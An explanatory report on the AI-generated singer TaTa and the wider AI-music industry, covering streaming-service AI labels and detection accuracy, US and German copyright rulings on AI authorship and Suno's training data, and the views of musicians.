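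Listeners can also flag songs as AI-generated and stop Spotify from recommending them, according to *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026). Judging by the blind test, the average listener is poor at recognizing AI-generated songs, so it's good that the tool mainly affects the person who uses it.

Separate "AI credits" list AI use in a song's vocals, instruments and lyrics individually, so a person can sing over a generated backing track without appearing to have generated everything. But the credits are voluntary. An artist can hide a generated vocal by leaving out the credit, so a missing credit doesn't show that a song was made without AI.

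### Deezer's labels and fraud counts

Deezer, a French streaming service, uses detection software rather than relying on artists to disclose their use of AI. Since June 2025 it has labeled albums that contain AI-generated tracks, and it keeps the tracks it detects out of recommendations. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) announced that before the end of 2026 users would also be able to exclude fully AI-generated music from their search results.

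The same announcement has the company's counts. AI-generated tracks make up more than half of all deliveries on peak days, and between January 2025 and August 2026 Deezer detected over 42 million of them. Yet they account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks have 2 percent of all plays and 85 percent of these are fake, real people account for

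0.02 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.003

or 0.3 percent of all plays. AI music has taken over the upload queue without taking over people's listening.

The fraud works because services divide royalties according to plays. A fraudster uploads thousands of generated songs and has automated accounts play each one a modest number of times, so no song attracts attention. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a man from North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties this way. Human-made songs would work too, but producing enough of them would cost far more. Deezer says it withholds royalties for fake plays, and it plans to delete tracks that it links to fraud or that nobody has played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*).

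There is no sign that anyone faked TaTa's plays. A fraudster would be unlikely to put a famous producer in the video, and 45,000 streams would be too few to justify the effort.

Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it profits when people worry about AI music, which is a reason to read its publicity carefully. For example, it reports that 74 percent of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, while 57 percent of the people who joined from other services in October 2026 had at least one such track. The two figures describe different groups, and a single track among thousands is enough to put someone in the 57 percent.

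### How often detectors are wrong

A generator's decoder builds up the sound in stages, each of which increases the number of values per second. This tends to leave faint, evenly spaced peaks in the recording's frequency spectrum. For instance, a stage that turns 8,000 values per second into 32,000 can leave peaks at multiples of 8,000 hertz. Few listeners would notice these peaks, but software can detect them. Because developers build their decoders differently, the pattern may also reveal which generator made the song.

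In its announcement, Deezer lists Suno among the generators it can detect but gives no error rate. In work published in 2025, the company's researchers trained a detector that was 99.8 percent accurate in the laboratory, but they warned that this number was misleading. Accuracy fell sharply when they altered the recordings, for example by shifting the pitch, and a detector trained on one decoder often missed music from another. Deezer says its system has since become much better at recognizing music from unfamiliar generators.

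Even a small error rate matters at this scale. Suppose that a detector catches a share s of AI tracks, wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and that a share a of all tracks is AI-generated. The chance that a flagged track really is AI-generated is:

P(AI | flag) = s·a ÷ (s·a + f·(1 − a))

If a detector catches 99.8 percent of AI-generated tracks (s = 0.998) and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of human-made ones (f = 0.002), then 99.8 percent of its flags are right among new uploads, about half of which are AI-generated. In a collection where only one track in a hundred is AI-generated, 83 percent of its flags are right, so about one flagged track in six would be human-made. If Deezer receives 90,000 human-made tracks a day, the detector would wrongly flag 180 of them.

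Deezer has not published its system's rate of false alarms, but the survey of new subscribers' playlists offers a rough check on it. If the rate were f = 0.002, a listener with 1,000 human-made songs would have a probability of 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent, of having at least one wrongly flagged. Deezer found AI tracks in only 57 percent of libraries. If a typical library has 1,000 songs, the rate must be below about 0.08 percent, and well below that if most of the tracks flagged were in fact made with AI.

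Songs like TaTa's are harder for software to identify as AI-generated than songs taken straight from Suno. Timbaland adjusts and layers Suno's output in Ableton, which can weaken or move the traces used for detection. A song can also combine a human vocal with a generated backing track, and someone has to decide how much generated sound makes it "fully" AI-generated.

### Bans elsewhere

Some companies exclude AI music, but their rules differ. In November 2025 the American radio company iHeartMedia told its stations not to play AI music with synthetic vocalists presented as human. In January 2026 Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music that AI generates wholly or in substantial part. That month Sweden's official chart excluded "Jag vet, du är inte min", a folk-pop song with millions of streams, because its compilers judged the song to be mainly AI-generated.

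Most people in the 2026 Ipsos survey would agree with the Swedish rule. According to Wendel, 60 percent thought fully AI-generated tracks shouldn't appear in major charts alongside human-made ones, and 80 percent wanted labels on both fully generated and AI-assisted music. Billboard, however, let Monet and Breaking Rust chart in 2025.

The case most relevant to TaTa is "I Run" by the British dance act Haven. One of its makers sang the vocal in late 2025 and used Suno to turn his voice into a woman's. Record companies complained that the result imitated the singer Jorja Smith, streaming services took the song down, and the compilers of the British chart left it out. Haven then rerecorded the vocal with a human singer, and the new version charted. Using a real performance didn't prevent the first version's removal, though the dispute was mainly about its resemblance to Smith's voice. Nobody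 has publicly made such a complaint about TaTa.

### Labels for "Glitch x Pulse" and "Not So Bad"

Based on the makers' descriptions, TaTa's two solo singles would fall into different categories under most of the streaming services' rules. MusicRadar described the TaTa of 2025 as a virtual vocalist made with Suno, while the label says a woman sang "Not So Bad" and AI helped with the arrangement.

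| Label or rule | "Glitch x Pulse" | "Not So Bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify credit for AI vocals | yes | no, unless software converted the voice |
| Spotify credit for AI instruments | yes | yes |
| Spotify credit for AI lyrics | no | no |
| Deezer label for fully AI-generated music | likely | unlikely |
| Bandcamp's ban | applies | depends on how much of the arrangement AI made |
| Swedish chart's exclusion | probably applies | probably doesn't apply |

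The lyrics of "Glitch x Pulse" are human-written if its credits are accurate. Deezer might still label the song as AI-generated, because its detector analyzes the sound and not who wrote the words. iHeartMedia's rule against synthetic vocalists who pretend to be human seems not to cover the song, because Stage Zero was publicly saying in June 2025 that its vocalist wasn't human.

Spotify gives its badge to the artist, so a badge for TaTa would cover both singles. She would have been an obvious candidate in June 2025, when Stage Zero presented her with a generated voice, a synthetic face and an invented identity. The hybrid artist of 2026 is a borderline case because the profile represents a real woman, according to the label, but the name and face still belong to a character. Gorillaz also perform as characters, but people drew those characters, and the public knows who the musicians are.

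No one has publicly reported whether Spotify has given her the badge. If it has, "Not So Bad" is excluded from recommendations along with the earlier songs, even if a woman sang all of it. The makers now have a financial reason to insist that TaTa is partly human, but they began using the word "hybrid" months before Spotify announced the badge, so that can't be why they started. If Spotify asks for proof, the performer could identify herself to the company without making her name public.

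## Who owns the songs, and the lawsuits over Suno's training data

Whether a person sang "Not So Bad" also affects who owns it. US copyright law protects a vocal sung by a person, but probably not one generated by Suno. Protection can differ for each part of a song, so a TaTa single could combine copyrighted lyrics with a backing track that anyone may copy.

### The parts of a TaTa song

US copyright law recognizes two works in a recorded song. The musical work consists of the melody, the harmony and any lyrics, and usually belongs to the songwriters or their publishers. The sound recording is one fixed performance of that work, and usually belongs to a record label. When another singer records a cover, it is a new sound recording of the same musical work.

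| Part | Owner if people made it | Owner if AI generated it |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | the lyricists, or a company that bought their rights | nobody |
| Melody and harmony | the composer | nobody |
| Arrangement | the arranger, for the new parts, if the composer agreed to it | nobody |
| Sound recording | the performers and producer, or their label by contract | nobody |
| Voice | no copyright, but singers can often object to imitations | nobody |
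| Picture of the character | the artist, or the artist's employer | nobody |
| Name of the character | no copyright, but the company using it can have a trademark | the same |

Legal protection for voices comes mostly from state law. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford for hiring an imitator to sing in a commercial, and in 2024 Tennessee extended its law to AI imitations. But these rights belong to real people, so if Suno generated TaTa's voice in 2025, Stage Zero couldn't use them to stop a rival from generating a similar one.

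Stage Zero could object if the rival also used her name and misled buyers. Trademark law protects names that customers use to identify where a product comes from, whether or not a human thought of them. The name "TaTa Taktumi" may therefore be the company's most secure property.

### The rule of human authorship

The leading case on AI authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. The judges pointed out that the Copyright Act makes little sense for a machine. For example, a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and it can pass to the author's heirs. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026, so the decision stands.

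The court in *Thaler* didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute when working with AI, because Thaler had named no human author. The Copyright Office had addressed that question two months earlier, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that people own whatever they created themselves if it is still perceptible in the result. They can also own a creative selection or arrangement of generated material, and creative changes to it. But the Office found that prompts alone don't give the user enough control to count as authorship, at least with the technology of the time.

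Jason Allen is challenging the part about prompts. He entered at least 624 of them into the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and he sued in 2024 after the Copyright Office refused to register it. People who agree with him often compare prompting to photography, since photographers own pictures of scenes they didn't create. Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a guide for Suno users, mentions the comparison but notes that a typed prompt generally involves less creative direction than a photograph. A photographer who moves the camera also knows roughly what will change in the picture.

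The Copyright Office's view doesn't bind judges, but it matters because the owner of an American work normally has to register it before suing anyone for copying it. Applicants must disclose any substantial AI-generated material and leave it out of the claim, and they can lose the registration if they conceal it.

### Demo, prompt, selection and editing

Timbaland's best claim to ownership comes from his demo. If he composes a melody and listeners can still hear it in Suno's version, he owns that melody. The Copyright Office took this approach with an artist who uploaded her own drawing to an image generator, and her registration covered only the parts of the drawing that remained visible. Timbaland says Suno also adds to his melodies. Nobody would own the added notes, and he might need the original demo to prove which notes were his.

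Owning the melody doesn't give him the recording, however. Copyright in a sound recording covers only the actual sounds in it, and US law lets anyone imitate them with new sounds. When Suno restyles a demo, it normally generates all the sound again. So Timbaland could own the musical work in a TaTa song while nobody owned the recording, which is the part a record label mainly deals in. (The same rule would have made it harder for K Fresh to claim the sound of the remix than to claim the music in it.)

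Prompts have weaker legal protection, as Timbaland seems to have known when he asked Rolling Stone not to print his. Copyright doesn't cover short phrases or working methods, and a description of a snare drum is a bit of both. A long, original prompt could be protected as a piece of writing, but that would only stop people from copying the text. It wouldn't give him ownership of the songs it produced. Secrecy protects prompts better, so it was sensible to ask the reporter to leave them out.

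The critic whose essay Michigan Public carried found the request ironic, since Timbaland had shrugged off Suno's use of other people's recordings. Someone can consistently believe that software may learn from music and still not want a magazine to print his notes, but Timbaland wanted the kind of control over his instructions that the musicians in Suno's training data never had over their recordings.

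In the Copyright Office's view, choosing one version out of twenty doesn't make anyone its author, however good the choice is. Combining several generated pieces can create a copyright, but only in the combination. Somebody probably joined the two halves of "Glitch x Pulse", but the Office looks closely at any claim to a selection of fewer than four items. Even if a claim to that combination succeeded, a stranger could copy either half alone.

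Editing helps an ownership claim most when it adds something audible. If Timbaland plays a new drum part over Suno's output in Ableton, he owns the drum part. Making the bass slightly louder probably adds nothing he can own. A singer who records over a generated backing track creates a sound recording of her voice, so the human vocal on "Not So Bad" would be worth more to the label than any number of prompts.

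### What Suno gives a paying user

Suno's current terms took effect on 3 September 2026. Suno gives Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in output that it owns and that came from their submissions, according to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*. If no human wrote a melody, there is no copyright for Suno to pass on. Suno and the subscriber can't create one by agreement, because a contract binds only the people who accept it, while a copyright owner can enforce their rights against people who never agreed to anything.

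Suno expressly declines to promise that copyright exists in any output, as Terms.Law points out. *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, from PCAM, a British society for composers and producers, calls Suno's assignment of rights "legally meaningless in practice". That goes too far, because the assignment at least stops Suno from claiming the song later. It could also transfer real rights in countries that protect computer-generated music.

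British law gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it, though Terms.Law notes that the rule hasn't been tested on modern AI music. Hong Kong, where Pacific Music Group is based, has nearly the same rule. A fully generated TaTa song could therefore have a copyright owner in Hong Kong but not in the United States.

Suno has changed its public explanation of who owns the songs. After the Warner settlement, it told subscribers in its help text that "you generally are not considered the owner of the songs", as Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership* reported. In *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), Suno wrote that songs from paid plans "remain yours to use". Both statements are consistent with subscribers having permission to sell a song but no copyright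 in it.

The permission now depends on downloading. Pro subscribers pay $10 a month for 20 song downloads, and Premier subscribers pay $30 for 60. Free users get seven in total, for personal use only. These limits hardly affect a company that releases a few singles a year, especially since Premier users can download without limit from Suno Studio, a professional editor. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, one download also includes all of a song's stems, which Timbaland would need for his work in Ableton.

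Suno's ban on selling remixes probably doesn't apply to Timbaland's reworkings of his own demos. Subscribers may not sell songs made with Suno's remix features, even on paid plans, and Covers, the feature Timbaland used, works much like a remix tool. But ConductAtlas' *Remix Output Jointly Owned with Remixer* quotes a clause that divides ownership of a remix between "you and the Remixer", which suggests that the rule is about reworking another user's song. As an adviser to Suno, Timbaland may also have an agreement that differs from the public terms.

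In return, users grant Suno a permanent, irrevocable license to copy, modify and distribute what they submit, which Terms.Law says includes using it to improve Suno's AI models. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the company trained v6 partly on user data, but he didn't say whether that meant uploads, generated songs or ratings. His statement still makes it more plausible that Suno trained on some of the demos Timbaland uploaded, including ones that other artists had sent him.

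If a song infringes someone's rights, the user carries most of the risk. Suno gives no warranty that using its output is lawful, as ConductAtlas' *No Warranty Output Will Not Infringe Third-Party Rights* documents. It limits its total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the last six months, whichever is more. For a Premier subscriber paying $30 a month, that limit is $180.

### Universal and Sony against Suno

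The three major record groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in a Massachusetts federal court in June 2024. They listed 560 recordings as examples, because Suno wouldn't disclose what it had trained on. In its answer that year, Suno said it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, presumably including theirs. By October 2026 it had also admitted taking training audio from YouTube with the download tool YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). The two sides therefore argue more about whether Suno's actions were legal than about what it did.

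Warner has settled, but Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. During their first case, they got access to Suno's training data and found many more of their recordings in it. In August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused to let them add 61,026 works to that case and suggested a separate one. They filed it on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports.

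The number of recordings matters because US law allows fixed damages per work, from $750 up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For the second suit alone, that gives:

60,202 × $750 = $45,151,500

60,202 × $150,000 = $9,030,300,000

Suno could easily afford the lower total. The higher one exceeds the $5.4 billion that investors valued the company at in June 2026. Courts sometimes count an album as one work, which would reduce both totals.

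On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. The same day, he set 22 June 2027 as the date for motions that could decide the first case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, although Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) had predicted one for the summer of 2026.

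### The arguments over fair use

Fair use is the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge considers the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Suno argues that it copied recordings only in a back-end process the public never sees, and only to make a new product. On this view, the model learns things no one can own, such as how a chorus usually follows a verse. The rule about sound recordings strengthens the argument, because if anyone may lawfully imitate the sound of a record, a generator that does so takes nothing the law reserves for the label. In 2025, two federal judges also ruled that training language models on books was fair use, in cases against Anthropic and Meta.

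Universal and Sony can reply that fair use is harder to defend for songs than for books. A chatbot does many things that a novel doesn't, but Suno took entire songs and sells a service that makes more songs for the same listeners. The judge in the Meta case ruled for the company but thought that flooding a market with competing works could often defeat fair use. The labels rely on this theory, called market dilution, and cite Deezer's report that AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads in July 2026.

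Deezer also found that real listeners play very little AI-generated music, which weakens the labels' evidence of dilution. The labels will need to show lost sales or a convincing forecast of them. Even so, their argument about competition seems stronger against Suno than it was against chatbot makers, because Suno's product is so similar to the labels' own.

They can also point out that licensing is possible, because Suno now does it. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, started selling a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). At three minutes each, those files would last 8,900 hours, a little more than the open model Muse used. But the two judges in the book cases refused to count lost training fees as harm. They reasoned that the argument is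 circular, because a company owes such a fee only if it needed permission.

The labels have a separate claim that could succeed even if training was fair use. YouTube scrambles part of each media file's address with a regularly changing code called a rolling cipher. YouTube's player and YT-DLP can both unscramble the address. US law forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. Suno can argue that the cipher isn't an access control because anybody can watch the videos for free. The labels reply that it controls access to the file. The court hasn't decided this yet.

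Suno also accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music. This is probably its weaker defense, because copyright is meant to let owners sue over their own recordings.

### The Warner settlement

Warner settled with Suno on 25 November 2025. Suno agreed to build new models on licensed music, retire the old ones and restrict downloads. Artists could choose whether to let Suno use their names, voices and compositions in new AI songs. Suno also bought Songkick, Warner's concert-listing service. The companies didn't disclose the amounts paid.

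Timbaland called the settlement "disruptive", according to Music Business Worldwide. That is an odd word for a deal that made Suno a partner of one of the three companies that dominate the record business. He had two reasons to want the lawsuits to end, as an adviser to Suno and as the producer of a singer who depends on it.

Suno carried out much of the agreement in September 2026, when it limited downloads and replaced its models with v6. In the second suit, Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). This could have happened if the user data included songs from the older models, because v6 would then have learned indirectly from the labels' recordings. Brody also told Axios that v6 incorporates technical and preference "learnings" from its predecessors.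 If the labels are right, Stage Zero can't get out of the dispute simply by making TaTa's next song with v6.

Universal might instead accept a settlement like the one it reached with Udio, Suno's main competitor. Udio's users can make songs there but can't take them off the platform. Such a rule at Suno would have made TaTa's career impossible, because Stage Zero couldn't have put the songs on Spotify. In July, Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* (2026) listed Sony's lawsuits against both companies as still open.

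Label settlements don't necessarily satisfy musicians. Tech Times reported in June 2026 that the American Federation of Musicians had sued Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements. In September, the songwriter Jason Isbell and others filed a class action accusing Suno of exploiting artists' identities without consent. Suno says the suit has no merit.

### GEMA's victory in Munich

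GEMA sued Suno in Munich on 21 January 2025. The court planned to rule on 12 June 2026 but postponed the ruling to 31 July for administrative reasons (Wieduwilt, 2026, *GEMA vs Suno verdict pushed from June to July 31, 2026*). GEMA won on nearly every point. The court ordered Suno to stop infringing the songs and to disclose its revenue, and it will set the damages later.

The case was about six well-known compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". US law allows imitating the sound of a recording, but that didn't help Suno because the case concerned melodies, not recordings. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes how GEMA tested Suno's v3.5 and v4 models. GEMA prompted them with each song's title, its original lyrics and a style, but no musical notes. It repeated the prompt between four and 176 times, depending on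 the song, and got music with recognizable parts of the original.

Suno objected that GEMA had steered the model toward the originals. The large number of attempts does matter. If one result in 50 resembled the original, 176 attempts would give a

1 − 0.98¹⁷⁶ ≈ 0.97

or 97 percent chance of finding at least one. So the test doesn't show how often ordinary users would get a copy. But repetition can't explain where the melody came from. Even if there were only three plausible choices for each note, a particular run of 20 notes would come up by chance once in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, attempts. The court reasonably concluded that the models had memorized the songs.

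The judges concluded from this that the models contained copies, in the way an MP3 file contains a song without storing every detail of the sound. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that a British court had taken the opposite view in a case about an image generator. European law lets companies copy works to analyze them, but the Munich judges held that this exception doesn't cover songs that stay retrievable in the finished model. The exception also requires lawful access to the works, which the judges found Suno had lost by getting around the rolling cipher.

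The judges also applied American law to the training in the United States and found that it wasn't fair use. They distinguished the two book cases because nobody in those cases had shown that the models' output closely resembled the books. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* (2026) presents this as confirmation that US law requires a license. But a German court can't settle that question, and its decision doesn't bind Judge Saylor.

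Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the ruling rested on a "fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology and that it was considering an appeal. In early September it still had time to file one. An appeal would go to the higher court in Munich, which already has OpenAI's appeal in an earlier GEMA case about song lyrics. Suno also faces lawsuits from the Danish society Koda and the music publisher Round Hill.

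### What a loss for Suno would do to released songs

If Universal and Sony win, the court will have decided that Suno unlawfully copied their recordings during training. Suno would have to pay damages, and might have to change or destroy its models. The ruling wouldn't make "Glitch x Pulse" illegal, because somebody would still have to show that the song itself copies protected parts of an earlier one. Terms.Law raises the possibility that a court could treat every Suno song as derived from the training data, but judges in lawsuits over books have rejected similar claims where the plaintiffs couldn't point to similar output.

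An order against the old models would also have little practical effect on TaTa's first two singles, because Suno has already retired those models and the finished audio files can be played without the software that made them.

The Munich decision makes Suno, not the person who typed the prompt, responsible for copies the service generates. But the court did not rule on users who then release such a song on Spotify, which would involve new copying by the user or the label. Under US law, they could be liable even if they had never heard the original. The older models are also a concern for TaTa, because Suno's v4 was current until May 2025 and may have made some of the songs that existed at her launch.

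The risk for any one song is probably small. GEMA got close copies by entering famous lyrics, but the lyrics of "Glitch x Pulse" are new. Timbaland's own demo would also make the result closer to his melody. No one has publicly claimed that a TaTa song copies theirs.

A fair use win for Suno would mean that it was allowed to train its model, but it wouldn't strengthen Stage Zero's claim to own the songs. Copyright would still cover only the parts that people made.

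### What Pacific Music Group would have to check

An advertiser that wanted to use "Not So Bad" would need one license for the musical work and another for the recording, and would want a promise that nobody else can claim to own either. As TaTa's label, Pacific Music Group would have to be able to make that promise.

The label would need written agreements from everyone who contributed, including the lyricists, the performer and any loopmakers whose work is in the demo. Under US law, one co-writer can't grant an exclusive license without the others, so a missing signature could leave the label without exclusive rights. The performer should also consent in writing to any AI processing of her voice.

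The label would then need evidence of which parts people made. The original demo and the raw vocal takes would support its claim better than a list of prompts. With those recordings, the label could register the human parts and leave out the rest. It should also have records showing that somebody made and downloaded the song on a paid Suno plan, under the terms in force at the time.

Stage Zero still can't honestly offer an advertiser sole control over every sound in the song. If Suno generated the instrumental, other people could sample that part freely in the United States, and the advertiser would be paying mainly for the vocal, the lyrics and TaTa's name. Suno also keeps a license to whatever the label submitted. An advertiser might accept these limits at a lower price.

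Distributors can block AI-made songs before any court rules on them. Axios reports that in April 2026 Believe, which owns the distribution service TuneCore, blocked music made with Suno, and that by September it had become one of Suno's partners. "Not So Bad" came out between those dates, so the label needed a distributor that still accepted such songs or would accept its account of how people had made this one.

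Wieduwilt noticed that the publicity for the signing didn't mention the lawsuits. Companies rarely advertise their legal risks, and the label may have dealt with them in the contract. The usual way is an indemnity, a promise by Stage Zero to cover the costs if somebody sues over a song. Since Suno would owe a Premier subscriber no more than $180, Stage Zero or its insurer would have to pay almost all of those costs.

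## What musicians and listeners say about AI singers

Some of the main objections to TaTa are about learning a craft, working with other people and making a living from music. These objections would stand even if Suno had licensed every recording it trained on. As part of his defense, Timbaland says he discovered Suno when he thought his career was finished.

### Timbaland's defense

Michigan Public quoted Timbaland as saying in March 2025, "I thought it was over." He was turning 53 and could still program drums, but he felt that they no longer hit "the same way in this generation". Then he took up Suno, which he later called his *Thriller*, after Michael Jackson's best-selling album.

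Timbaland's best argument is about speed. A producer with an idea for a guitar part normally has to find a guitarist, agree on a time and explain the idea, and by then may no longer care about it. While you wait for people, "you can lose that spark," he told the New York Times, in a passage that The Timbaland Passion reprints. With Suno he can hear a rough version while he still remembers what he wanted. According to People of Color in Tech, he told Billboard that AI had cut three months' work to two days. If that's right, he can try about 45 ideas in the time one used to take.

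Timbaland can also finish old music, of which he and Portillo had "stacks", according to Rolling Stone India. The claim that AI takes nobody's job is quite convincing for these songs, because nobody was going to hire a singer for unused beats. It doesn't hold for new songs, for which Timbaland would otherwise have called a singer.

Timbaland also defends Suno by comparing it to earlier tools: drum machines, samplers and Auto-Tune, which corrects a singer's pitch. In the 2024 interview that Rolling Stone India carried, he said that singers use so much Auto-Tune that he doesn't know what their voices sound like, and that Suno "doesn't replace anything." He has also argued that digital tools weakened basic skills long before AI, since a producer with a chord machine doesn't need to know how to play chords. A critic could take that as a reason not to weaken those skills further with AI.

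Timbaland's praise is probably sincere, but as an adviser to Suno he has a strong reason to deny that it replaces people, especially if he holds shares. WBUR (2026) put the company's value at $2.45 billion in February 2026, nearly five times what it was when he joined, and that figure has more than doubled since.

### Young Guru, Wes Beats and the NPR critic

Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime engineer, responded to the TaTa announcement on Instagram. "I swear I love you bro but this ain't it," he wrote, as quoted in *Timbaland On "Signing" AI Generated Artist TaTa* (2025). He said he had students who worshipped Timbaland and would conclude that "if Tim can do it", they could too.

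Timbaland can't answer this objection by pointing to his own skill. He can tell which of twenty generated versions is worth keeping because he has made beats for three decades, and a student who starts with Suno doesn't have that experience. His demonstrations could also teach bad habits, since he posted a remix of K Fresh's beat without checking who owned it.

The producer Wes Beats objected on behalf of people who had spent years learning the craft. He said he had given up time with his family to learn it, and that seeing major figures turn to AI "feels like a slap in the face". Effort alone doesn't entitle anyone to an audience, and new instruments have made some old skills less valuable. But Timbaland made his name when producers still needed those years of practice, and he doesn't have to start a career now.

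The NPR critic whose essay Michigan Public carried believes that a personal style comes from trial and error, so a tool that skips the errors would produce more music but fewer new styles, "massively scaling up the production of derivative art". The critic recalls that in 2006 Timbaland told The Guardian he had about a thousand reels of unused music and didn't like to look back, but with Suno he has gone back to his archive. The New York Times also found that "Glitch x Pulse" resembled his earlier records. That fits the critic's argument, though many producers repeat themselves in their fifties without AI.

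The critic also suspects that AI lets Timbaland "bypass the accountability of human interaction". Suno can produce a chord that surprises him, but using it in place of a musician could mean that fewer newcomers gain experience by working with him, as Nate Hills, known as Danja, did. Hills was a little-known keyboard player when he started working with Timbaland. He co-produced "SexyBack" and went on to make hits for Britney Spears.

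Timbaland still works with people. Alabama Public Radio (2026) interviewed him in July about *Resurrection*, a mixtape he made with the singer Chlöe Bailey. In October he released *Seven Trumpets*, a joint album with the gospel rapper 1K Phew, according to Apple's *Timbaland* page. Both collaborators are named on the covers, but a generator can more easily replace a keyboard player or backing singer few listeners have heard of, and neither record's publicity shows how many of those he hired.

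### Ne-Yo's line

In an airport interview about TaTa, Ne-Yo said he supports "an actual songwriter" or producer who uses AI as a tool, according to Stereogum. But of people who only know how to write prompts, he said, "In my personal opinion that's cheating."

By this standard TaTa is acceptable, since Timbaland is a producer and "Glitch x Pulse" has four credited lyricists. But the test depends on who people are rather than what they did on a particular song, so Timbaland could type one sentence, release the first result and still pass. It would be fairer to ask what people contributed to each record. "Glitch x Pulse" probably passes that test too, if the makers' account of the demo and the lyrics is true.

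Ne-Yo is a singer, but his rule mentions only songwriters and producers, so it would allow a record on which nobody sings. That matters for Xania Monet, whose voice is generated. TheGrio's *Timbaland teams with Suno and Warner to redefine artist power* (2025) reports that the singers Kehlani, K. Michelle and Victoria Monét criticized Xania Monet, while Timbaland said she was "killing it". Because neither will hire her, a singer looking for work may not care whether the person using Suno is a poet, like Xania Monet's creator, or has only typed a prompt.

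### Tyga's synthesizers and guitar solo

The rapper Tyga released *$TARFACE*, an album in the style of 1980s pop, on 31 July 2026. He at first denied using AI, according to KVPR's *Tyga and A.I. in music* (2026). When asked about programs like Suno in an interview published by Vibe on 6 August, he replied, "For sure." He used Suno for synthesizers and short guitar solos but wrote the songs and sang them himself, according to 101.1 The Beat's *Tyga Says He Used AI To Make New Album* (2026).

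mxdwn quotes him as needing a guitar solo "done ASAP", which is Timbaland's argument about speed again. The same article says that he made the production without AI. That can't be quite right if software generated the solo, because the instruments are part of the production.

Pitchfork gave the album 0.0 out of 10, a score it hadn't given a new album by a single artist since 2006. Its news director, Alex Suskind, told NPR that the score was partly a statement about what the album represents, but he also thought it sounded like "bad video game music". Tyga's earlier denials that he had used AI probably hurt the album's reception too. So the review doesn't show how critics would treat a good album whose maker was open about AI from the start.

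"Not So Bad" seems to divide the work in a similar way, with a human singer and some AI in the arrangement. Tyga was more specific about how he used AI than TaTa's label, which said only that the team used it selectively. Both approaches would satisfy Ne-Yo. A guitar solo is a small part of an album, but it can be a day's work for a session guitarist.

The Fader's *Tyga and Fenix Flexin are not beating the AI allegations* (2026) reports a case similar to Tyga's. The rapper Fenix Flexin admitted on 7 August that his hit "RUBBERZ" came from the AI platform Treblo, but said he hadn't known until after the song was mixed. The song reached number 58 on the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, and The Fader calls it the first fully AI-generated song to appear there.

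Suskind thinks AI use among musicians is "quite widespread". He cites Harvey Mason Jr., the head of the Recording Academy, who has been in sessions where people used AI for anything from a drum loop to an entire song. Young Guru's prediction about habits looks right so far, although there is no evidence that these musicians were following Timbaland.

### Is Suno like Auto-Tune?

Tyga also compared AI to Auto-Tune, saying that "real artists took it and used it" when others objected. The producer Flying Lotus told MusicRadar that the complaints reminded him of older ones about Auto-Tune and drum machines. Luke Steele of the band Empire of the Sun, quoted by mxdwn, called AI "a really smart guitar pedal". But the producer Jack Antonoff called musicians who use it "godless whores".

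Auto-Tune came out in 1997. It measures the pitch of a sung note and moves it to the nearest note of the chosen scale. If all twelve notes are allowed, the calculation is:

n = round(12 · log₂(f ÷ 440)) and f′ = 440 · 2^(n/12)

Here f is the frequency the singer produced, n is the distance in semitones from the A at 440 Hz to the nearest note, and f′ is the corrected frequency. A singer who aims for that A and hits 450 Hz is about 0.39 semitones sharp. This rounds to n = 0, so the software lowers the note to 440 Hz. Instant correction produces the robotic sound of Cher's 1998 hit "Believe", while slower correction is hard to notice. The software can only correct a note that someone has sung.

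PCWPlus makes the same distinction, pointing out that Auto-Tune changes a human performance while a generator can create melodies, arrangements or whole recordings. The difference is clearest in the kinds of paid work that each tool can replace:

| Tool | What a person must supply | Paid work it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Drum machine | a rhythm | session drummers |
| Sampler | an existing recording | musicians who would have played the part |
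| Auto-Tune | a sung performance | retakes and pitch editing |
| AI music generator | a prompt | singers, players, arrangers, composers and mixing engineers |

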